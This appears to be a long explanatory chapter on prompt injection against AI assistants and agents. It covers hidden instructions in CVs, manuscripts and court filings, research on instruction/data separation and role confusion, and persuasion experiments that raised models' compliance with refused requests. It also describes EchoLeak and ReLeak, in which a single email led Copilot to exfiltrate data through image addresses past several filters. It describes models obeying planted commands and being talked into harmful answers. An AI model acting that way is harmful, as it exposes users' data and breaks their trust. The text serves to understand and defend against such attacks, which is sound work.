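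An image can carry instructions as written words, which many models can read in a photograph or screenshot, or as changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which a user asked a harmless question about an image with altered pixels, and the model followed the instruction hidden in it. The same method worked with sound.

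An agent's saved memory differs from the other routes because the attacker usually can't write to it directly. Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or the state of a project. A planted instruction normally disappears from the context window when the session ends, but if the agent has copied it into its notes, the software may load it again weeks later, after the user has deleted the email it came from. By then it looks like the agent's own record, so a user puzzled by the agent's behaviour has little reason to suspect an old message.

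### The six classes in "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks on agents into six classes by the part of the system each targets. Content injection traps exploit the difference between the page a person sees and the text behind it, as Saxton's hidden instructions did. Semantic manipulation traps slant the wording of a source so that the agent reaches the conclusion the attacker wants, without giving it any orders. Cognitive state traps corrupt an agent's memory or the documents it consults. Behavioural control traps are explicit commands, for instance to send private data to the attacker or to start more agents under the attacker's control.

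The remaining two classes involve more than a single agent. Systemic traps target many agents at once. For example, a false financial report might lead trading agents built on similar models to sell the same shares at the same time. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent against the person supervising it, such as by wearing her down with requests for approval. The classes overlap, since an attacker can use hidden text in an email to instruct the agent to send files.

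The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others. Its evidence for systemic traps includes some simulations with groups of AI agents, as well as events that involved no language models, such as the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market and fake traffic reports sent to navigation apps. Its main evidence for human-in-the-loop traps is a report of one incident, in which hidden text made AI summarisers present the commands for installing ransomware as repair instructions.

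Matija Franklin, the paper's first author, wrote on X that the attacks weren't theoretical and that every type had documented proof-of-concept attacks, The Decoder reported. The paper, however, describes one kind of systemic trap as "currently more hypothetical". In this trap, the attacker splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces for several agents to reassemble. The classification is useful for identifying what could go wrong, but an attack's inclusion doesn't mean that anybody has carried it out.

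### Hidden text in CVs

Many people who hide text from human readers are not criminals. Website owners were putting white words on white backgrounds 25 years ago to deceive search engines (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*). Job applicants now do the same to get past CV-screening software.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software looked for text too small or too pale to see, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. Together they flagged about 1% of the CVs, and manual checks suggest that roughly one flag in seven was wrong. The software may also have missed many cases. The team found no hidden text in 100 CVs that had passed, but a sample that small can't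 rule out hidden text in two or three of every hundred such CVs, which would be more than the software found.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction. Their hidden text listed skills or made-up experience, presumably so that the CVs would match more of the words in the job advertisement. By this count, fewer than one in a thousand of all the CVs contained a hidden instruction. Duke University's article on the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), does not make this distinction and describes all the flagged CVs, 1% of the total, as containing hidden instructions.

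Hiding text in CVs is also older than screening by language models. In one of the two sets of CVs, the share with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, while the hiring platform Greenhouse found it in 1%, according to New York Times figures that Entrepreneur repeated. The two firms may be counting different things.

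*ResumeShield* (2026) sums up experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once many applicants did.

### Hidden text in research papers

Some researchers who review papers submitted to journals and conferences now paste them into a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions for these chatbots in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden text asking for a favourable review. Some only asked for praise, while three listed strengths to stress and trivial weaknesses that the review could mention. The real number is probably higher, because authors can remove the text before they make a paper public.

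One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence, and the wording of the instructions supports him. All 18 papers asked the chatbot for praise, though a trap could have used a neutral or absurd request. Many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

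The evidence on whether such text works is mixed. Lin cites a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues in which it raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own brief test, the text made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism.

### A court filing in Connecticut

In the summer of 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed documents containing instructions in tiny white type for any AI system reading them to agree with the filing. Someone at the court noticed that the pages had more white space than his earlier ones, 404 Media reported. After the court warned him and called a hearing, he kept hiding text in new filings, but by then it was jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video.

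Elliott said he had been auditing the court to see whether it used AI to read his filings. Judge Walter Spader did not believe him. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's decision at length. He wrote that the court did not use AI to review filings, so the text had affected no ruling, but that the attempt itself was wrong. He compared it to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see or answer. Elliott may continue his case but must file on paper. According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, this is apparently the first such sanction in the United States.

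Brazilian courts have already dealt with planted instructions. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a court that fined two lawyers for white text aimed at its AI tools. The OECD incident record *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that the labour court's own AI tool detected a hidden instruction from a lawyer in Salvador.

Elliott's text might not have worked anyway. When 404 Media gave his motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, it produced a ruling against him. The reporters then asked about hidden instructions, and its reply was that it had noticed and ignored them. The ruling is better evidence than the reply because a model's account of how it reached an answer may be wrong, but one trial proves little.

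### Conferences that plant text themselves

Organisers of scientific conferences have planted instructions in papers to detect reviewers who use language models. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let its 2026 reviewers choose between two rules, one of which banned language models entirely. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model to include two particular phrases in its review. Software drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both phrases by accident.

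The phrases exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written with a language model by 506 people who had agreed not to use one. A person checked each case. Some of these reviewers had to review because they had submitted their own papers to the conference, and ICML rejected 497 such papers. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They admit that the method mainly catches careless people who paste a model's answer straight into the form. Reviewers could easily evade the method, which was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so the true number of violations is probably higher.

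In trials before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, while Saxton's agents followed none of theirs. The results probably differed because of what the instructions requested. A request to use a certain phrase in a review is harmless and resembles the guidance that reviewers normally get, much as Howard's equation resembled the rest of the quiz. A request for someone's configuration files doesn't belong on a council page.

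NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planted hidden text in its 2026 papers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for it, told The Transmitter that he found the text after converting a paper to another format. He first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating, and changed his mind only when he found the same kind of text in a second one. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may never hear this. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

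### Instructions in plain view

An attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction if only the assistant will read that part of the text, such as the end of the supplier's notice. Saxton's visible note reached his agents the same way the white text did. Franklin and colleagues describe tests in which ordinary pop-ups and phone notifications, which a person would have dismissed, drew agents away from their tasks. Removing hidden text before a model reads a page therefore solves only part of the problem.

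An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which rewriting research papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter for planted instructions would find nothing to remove from such a paper, and a journal can hardly ban persuasive writing.

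## Why language models follow instructions they were only meant to read

A planted instruction has no effect unless a model acts on it. The office manager asked her AI assistant for a summary, and a stranger used a notice to ask it for a remark about tulips. A human secretary would know at once that she worked for the manager, but the AI assistant gets both requests in a form that makes them much harder to tell apart.

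### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, ordinary software joins the system prompt, the office manager's request and the twenty messages into one text, with a marker at the start and end of each part. Another program, the tokenizer, replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The markers usually have reserved numbers, so a carefully built application can stop a stranger from putting a real marker into an email.

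The model converts each token's number into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it. This lets the model use a name near the beginning of a message to interpret a pronoun near the end. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the result at the final position. The sentence about tulips and the office manager's request both affect that result through the same steps.

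The markers also work by this route. Training often makes models respect them, but a marker is only one influence among many, including the text's wording, position and subject. In conventional computers, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, modern processors can mark a region of memory as not executable, and the hardware then won't run anything stored there, whatever it is. Language models have no equivalent way to mark an email so that nothing in it can be followed as an instruction.

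*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers back to a formatting trick. An early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with another sum, so users wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these words with reserved markers and began to rely on them for security as well.

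A hard barrier would be difficult to add, because a model has to understand a request in an email in order to summarise it. Users also sometimes want a model to follow a document, such as a set-up guide. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Calculate 24 plus 76", which is an order if the user has written "Execute this request" in front of it, but only text to summarise if she has written "Summarize this note". Markers don't help when the user pastes a document into the chat herself, because the software then labels every word of it as hers. Some of the reviewers whom ICML caught presumably pasted documents in this way.

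### The separation score

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a harmless email. Daniel writes about a team-building event and asks the recipient to confirm receipt. The user asks a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 only to summarize the email, and the system prompt forbids the model to obey requests in emails. The model sends Daniel a confirmation anyway.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave models a main task and slipped in a small extra one, which they call a probe. In one example, the main task is to say whether a text about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model should answer the probe if it is in the instruction, but treat it as part of the text if it appears there. The answer, "murder", would hardly ever appear in a response to the main task alone, so its presence shows that the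 model carried out the probe.

In theory, the separation score is the average difference between the model's possible outputs in the two cases. Nobody can calculate that for a real model, because there are far too many possible outputs, so in practice the researchers run every probe both ways and count the telltale words:

separation score = (probes carried out in the instruction but not in the data) ÷ (probes carried out in the instruction)

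Suppose a model receives 100 probes and carries out 80 of them when they are in the instruction. When the same 80 are in the data, it carries out 60 and ignores 20. Its separation score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The 20 probes it didn't carry out in the instruction don't affect this score, even if it carried some of them out in the data, but they lower its utility score, which is the share of all probes it carries out in the instruction, here 80%.

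The separation score means little without the utility score. A weak model might carry out only ten of the 100 probes when they appear in the instruction, and one of those ten when it appears in the data. It would score 90% on separation because it can't do much.

The researchers tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 9,160 items. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for a small Phi-3 model to 73.2% for Google's Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B probably scored highest partly because it was less capable, since its utility was only 36.7%. GPT-4 had a utility of 83.3% and a separation score of 20.8%. Within a family, the more capable model tended to have a lower separation score, perhaps because it could do both tasks at once.

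These first scores slightly understate how well the models can separate instructions from data. The researchers put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, although developers train models to obey users. When the researchers also told each model which part to obey, the average score rose from about 38% to 61%, and GPT-4 reached 95.3%. GPT-4 had helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, it carried out hundreds of probes it had been explicitly told to ignore.

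Further training raised the average separation score of the seven openly available models to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. They answered fewer of the probes partly because they had become worse at following instructions. None of these models is current, and the probes were harmless questions, not real attacks. An attacker could also still succeed against a model with a separation score of 95%, because he can try again after a failure.

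Some of the same researchers then changed the model itself. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a word enters the model as a different list of numbers depending on whether it belongs to the instruction or to the data. Every token therefore carries the distinction, not only a marker some distance away. *ASIDE* reports a much better separation score with no loss of utility on two measures. The software still has to identify which text is data, so the method would not help a user who pastes in a document as part of her own request.

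### Role confusion

The separation score shows that models follow instructions in text they were only meant to read, but not why. A model might register that a command came from an email and follow it anyway, or it might fail to register the source. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation and looked for evidence inside the models.

While a model processes text, each token has a list of numbers at every layer, called its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from hidden states (unrelated to the probes in the separation test). Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage behind the markers for different roles, such as system prompt, user, tool output, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and the answer itself. Because the words were identical each time, the probe could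 learn only what the markers changed. In ordinary conversations, the text behind the user's marker also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned to recognize the style instead of the marker. For any token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness".

The first test was a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. The researchers then put the whole conversation behind the user's markers, as if a user had typed all of it. The reasoning still scored 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

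They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time putting the users' messages behind the markers for tool output, where an instruction planted in a web page would also appear. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the hidden states had followed the markers, Userness would have dropped to about zero. They reflected how the text sounded far more than how it was marked.

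Position had a similar effect in the one model tested for it. Text at the very beginning scored close to 100% for the system role even without a marker, while a genuine system prompt a hundred tokens later scored about 5%.

Ye and colleagues got six OpenAI models to comply with about 60% of harmful requests by imitating the models' own reasoning. The models otherwise refused almost all of these requests. Before the model produced any output, the probes could also predict which attempts would work. Across 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, 9% succeeded in the group that scored lowest for the reasoning role, compared with 90% in the group that scored highest.

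A second experiment was closer to ordinary prompt injection. An agent running the same model had to summarise web pages, and each page contained the same command to send a file of passwords to an outsider. The researchers varied only the text around the command, which sometimes included a plain statement about who had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

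### What the probes show about cause

Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion is the mechanism behind prompt injection. In one experiment, they had another model rewrite the imitation reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style clearly matters a great deal, but the new wording may have changed other things too, such as by making the attack easier to recognise, so the experiment doesn't prove that attacks failed because the role score fell. In the agent test, Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed, which makes the link more convincing, although it is still a correlation.

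A more direct test is to change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves differently. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They found a direction in its hidden states that distinguishes instructions from data, and they shifted the hidden states along it while the model was choosing between two tools. Shifts in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although a probe could already detect the distinction there. Shifts in layers 18 to 22 changed between 82% and 98% of choices. On a controlled set of attacks, a similar edit reduced the success rate from 46% to 26%. The distinction therefore influences what this model does, at least in its later layers. However, edits that worked for text from one kind of source transferred poorly to others, so there may be no single edit that makes the model treat text from any source as data.

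In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of five models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay. A probe could detect an attack from the first layer. The researchers also replaced a complying model's hidden state with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect in the early layers, but at the most effective late layer it reversed 77% to 92% of cases. Those attacks came in the user's own message. When the instruction was in a retrieved document, the replacement worked 43.3% of the time, and random numbers of the same size worked equally often, so the result is much weaker evidence about indirect prompt injection.

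The most awkward findings for Ye and colleagues come from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Dong, Liu and colleagues trained probes on models' hidden states to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained a planted instruction. The usual measure of such probes is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In eight models, including the very large Kimi-K3, the best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on kinds of attack and task that were not in the probes' training data. The hidden states thus contained a clear trace of the attack, yet the models could still obey the planted instruction.

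*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) examines 634 cases where the probe had correctly flagged an attack on one small model. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its output and then failed to act defensively. A model that had simply mistaken the attacker for its user would have no reason to mention a risk. The two accounts may still be compatible, because a hidden state can represent a passage as suspicious while also representing the command in it as the user's, and a probe can pick up information that later layers never use.

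Gupta and Tembey compared five internal measures on two models from 2026. Their version of the role probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless text (0.82 and 0.80 for the two models) better than it distinguished failed attacks from harmless text (0.63 and 0.76), as role confusion would predict. A measure of how much the model's final position attends to the trusted instruction was better still at identifying successful attacks (0.95 and 0.89). That attention tends to drop when an attack works. The comparison is limited because their probe measured resemblance to a system prompt, not to a user, and because they had added some attacks that were already known to work.

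Ye and colleagues also claim that when models resist planted instructions, they recognise a familiar attack rather than the source of the text. That would fit the fact that most leading models obeyed ICML's hidden request, while Saxton's agents ignored his. But the claim goes further than the measurements, which covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The strongest models of late 2026 may keep better track of sources. The safest conclusion is that models often give more weight to a text's style than to its markers, and that this contributes to successful attacks.

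### Persuasion experiments on models

If wording can outweigh a marker, the tricks that con artists use on people might work on models too. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked the model to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. Half the conversations used one of the seven principles of persuasion developed by Cialdini, a co-author of the paper, and the rest used a similar message without it. For authority, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, while the comparison message attributed the promise to a man who knew nothing about AI. Overall, the model complied 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% of the time with it.

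The team published a larger study in the journal PNAS, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The researchers asked about six regulated substances and held 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and type of message, or 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance, which included partial answers, from 35.3% to 51.3%.

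| Principle | Insulting the user, 2025: without and with persuasion | Regulated substances, 2026: without and with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32%, 72% | 25%, 35% |
| Commitment | 19%, 100% | 47%, 83% |
| Liking | 28%, 50% | 19%, 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12%, 23% | 24%, 31% |
| Scarcity | 13%, 85% | 54%, 63% |
| Social proof | 90%, 96% | 57%, 76% |
| Unity | 2%, 47% | 23%, 45% |

The direction of the effect is well established. In the second study, all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording, so the table is not a ranking of the principles. The measured size also depends on the comparison message. In the first study, the plain request for an insult worked 19% of the time, but the comparison message for unity, in which the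 user said that few people understood him, worked only 2% of the time, probably because the model responded with sympathy. The rise from 2% to 47% therefore exaggerates what the appeal to unity added.

The smaller effect in 2026 doesn't by itself show that models have become harder to persuade, because the requests also changed. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models respond to dangerous requests in general. None of the three models was its developer's strongest, and all the prompts were in English.

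Newer models sometimes recognize these tactics. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*) that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their time pressure less obvious.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about planted instructions. The persuader was the user, whom the model is meant to obey within limits, and persuasion weakened the model's refusal to do something harmful. The assistant is not meant to take instructions from the supplier's notice, so an instruction planted there works only if the assistant first treats it as an instruction. The persuasion studies did not test whether flattery or an expert's name makes that more likely.

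### OpenAI's account of real attacks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to AI systems, and that models not trained against such orders often obeyed them. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks now increasingly resemble social engineering.

One example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of ordinary tasks. Among them is an instruction for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. The email calls this a compliance check and states that the assistant has full authorisation. In testing, the attack on ChatGPT worked 50% of the time when the user asked it to thoroughly research the day's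 emails about the user's process for new employees.

The email uses the same methods as the fraudster's message to the office manager about new bank details. It refers to a meeting that supposedly took place, makes a routine request and claims an authority that the reader can't easily check. The user had also told the assistant to check every source that might be relevant, so looking up an employee's details could pass for part of the task.

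OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the 50% represents, or how many attacks it has compared over the years. Its observation may also partly reflect its own defences. If training and filters stop the crude attacks, the ones that still succeed will look like normal correspondence, whether or not attackers in general have become more subtle. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

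### Similar behaviour and different mechanisms

A person and a model can give in to the same appeal for different reasons. Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and don't know exactly what causes it, but they suspect training. Human writing contains many cases of people deferring to experts or returning favours, and developers then reward models for polite and cooperative answers. The team's survey results fit this explanation well. Telling a model that a survey of people had favoured a request made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AI systems had no effect. Human writing has many examples of people following other people's opinions, but very few of anyone following a poll of machines.

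Commitment may work through very different mechanisms in people and in language models. Cialdini attributes its effect on people to a wish to be consistent. In the 2025 experiment, the user first asked GPT-4o mini to call him a bozo, and it did. That exchange was still in the context window when he asked to be called a jerk, and it served as an example of how this assistant answers such requests. A program that computes likely continuations will tend to repeat the pattern without any wish to be consistent.

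The quality of the argument also seems to matter less to models than to people. Sinon needed a story that made sense, and he made sure the Trojans could check part of it. Ye and colleagues found that imitation reasoning worked almost as often with an absurd justification (60%) as with a plausible one (63%). Few people would hand over a dangerous recipe because the person asking was wearing a green shirt. The models seem to have accepted the text because it sounded like their own reasoning, almost regardless of its content.

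A model also normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, unlike the Trojans, who would have remembered a first liar when a second one arrived. An attacker whose message fails can therefore reword it and try again.

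## How the attacker uses the system's own permissions

Suppose the office manager's AI assistant follows the instruction in one of the attacker's reworded messages. The attacker still has no password for her mailbox and no account on her company's network. The assistant can open the mailbox because she gave it access, so what the attacker gains depends on what else she and her company allow it to do. Programmers encountered the same problem in the 1970s, in software that could not understand plain English.

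### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. They could also ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file that should receive it.

Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its programmers made the compiler record this in a statistics file, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX no matter who ran it.

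The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to write to that file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed it. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost those records. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

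Each obvious fix had a flaw. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on SYSX would have blocked people entitled to use files there. A ban on the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose.

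Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer gave it his permissions by starting it, and Tymshare had given it access to SYSX. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate to the operating system which of them it was acting for. It should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. The operating system would then have blocked the write to the billing file, because the customer had no right to change it.

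Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and they needed permission for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Capabilities

Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a thing and gives its holder access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file he had permission to write to, and Tymshare would give it another for the statistics file. Each time the compiler wrote something, it would have to use one of the two, which would show whose authority it was using. The customer could no longer make the compiler write to the billing file, because he had no capability for that file and typing its name would not create one.

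Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS relied on capabilities, so his essay partly promotes the company's product. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced several older mechanisms. His diagnosis holds even if that claim is wrong.

### Dishonest programs and misled ones

Hardy mentions Trojan horses only in passing, as the "companion problem". A Trojan horse exploits systems that give a program all the permissions of whoever starts it. Anderson's rigged text editor could copy a user's files because the user could open them. The editor's author had deliberately built in the theft, and the victim was the person who ran it.

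The person who ran Tymshare's compiler caused the damage by using a permission that belonged to the compiler and not to him. The compiler had no hidden function, so an expert who searched its code for one would not have found one.

Like the compiler, a hijacked AI assistant is an honest program misled by its input. But as with a Trojan program, the permissions it misuses belong to the person who runs it, and that person is the victim. Researchers therefore don't quite agree on whether to call it a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that uses permissions its own user lacks. In its example, an employee who can't open a personnel database gets everybody's salaries by asking an agent that can. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any agent tricked by planted text into using its permissions in unintended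 ways that serve the attacker.

The broader sense is more useful here, but the narrower one helps in choosing a remedy. A company can prevent the salary leak by limiting the agent to what the employee is allowed to see. The same rule does not protect the office manager, because her assistant already has only her permissions, and it is the email's writer who lacks them.

### What the inbox assistant may do

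A typical set of permissions for such an assistant might look like this:

| Permission | Who granted it | What an attacker could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the messages in her mailbox | The office manager, when she connected the assistant | Finding an invoice or a confidential offer |
| Read the shared files that she can open | The company's IT department, when it introduced the assistant | Finding contracts or staff records |
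| Send mail from her account | The office manager, when she switched on automatic replies | Sending a document to an outsider, or a false request to a colleague |
| Show links and pictures in its answers | The assistant's developer | Passing information to an outside server |

The attacker himself needs permission only to send a message to the user's mailbox, which anyone who knows the address can do.

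Each of these permissions is reasonable alone, but the combination creates a risk, and nobody in this example decided on the combination. The office manager may have used the assistant for months just to summarise her mail, when the worst a planted instruction could do was falsify a summary. When she switched on automatic replies, the summaries became riskier too, though nobody had changed how the assistant wrote them. Tymshare's debugging code became unsafe in the same way.

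Capabilities would partly protect the user. For the morning summary, the software could give the assistant a capability to read today's messages but none to send anything. If she asks the assistant to answer her suppliers, though, it needs to send mail, and the model generates the messages and recipients from a context window that includes the attacker's text.

Hardy's compiler would have used the right capability every time, because a programmer had decided in advance where each output went. A language model makes such decisions while it runs. Designs such as CaMeL restrict an agent's permissions so that less depends on the model's decisions.

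### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that companies use with their email and office documents. In January 2025, researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account.

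The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and its instructions seemed to address the employee. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because she didn't have to open the email or click on anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question later. If Copilot's search picked out the email as relevant, the software placed it in the context window along with the company's own documents.

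Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files and chat history, as well as the company's internal sites. It could read whatever she could read, according to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The attack could extract only what had reached the context window, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved, but the attacker could instruct Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item there.

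Copilot could not send email on its own, so EchoLeak got the data out through Copilot's permission to display pictures, which few people would think of as a way to send anything. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains the general method. When an answer contains a picture from an outside server, the user's browser automatically requests it from that server. The picture's address can include other information, which whoever runs the server can read. An employee would notice a broken picture at most.

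Microsoft had three protections in place: a classifier meant to detect planted instructions, the removal of outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which the browser could load pictures. The researchers got past all three. They bypassed the list through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch material from other sites on request. This service was a second confused deputy, and a closer match for Hardy's compiler, because it could reach servers that the answer could not.

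Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted outsider directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a program with more rights to reach protected files. On Unix, the second program would be one marked to run with its owner's rights, the kind that prompted the warning about Trojan Horses in the 1971 manual.

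### The repair and the question of harm

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered very long. He said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that a first attempt in April was not enough, because Microsoft found further problems in May. It also took time to find the right teams and explain the flaw to them, because this type of flaw was so new. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made the flaw public in June.

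Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft began to strip certain links and embedded images from external content, and let companies keep external messages away from Copilot in some situations. Stripping links and images blocks one way for data to leave the system, but it doesn't make the model better at telling whose instructions it is following.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before it affected anyone, and Aim knew of no victims. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". These statements are not fully independent, since Microsoft was much better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack. Still, nobody has produced evidence against them in the eighteen months since.

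The same record gives two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ largely over whether the damage counts as spreading beyond Copilot itself.

Only researchers testing EchoLeak are known to have extracted data with it, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. It was also less novel than its finders suggested. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already demonstrated in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, text from strangers and a way to get data out. Ravia claims more narrowly that the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious text or could extract only very limited data.

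On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, each of which began with an email (Simonovich, *ReLeak*, 2026). Microsoft had fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and again the researchers knew of no victims, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). One attack sent data out through a picture's address, and the others used a link to a saved file or code. The team said that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026). Blocking these routes one at a time evidently leaves others that researchers or attackers can find.

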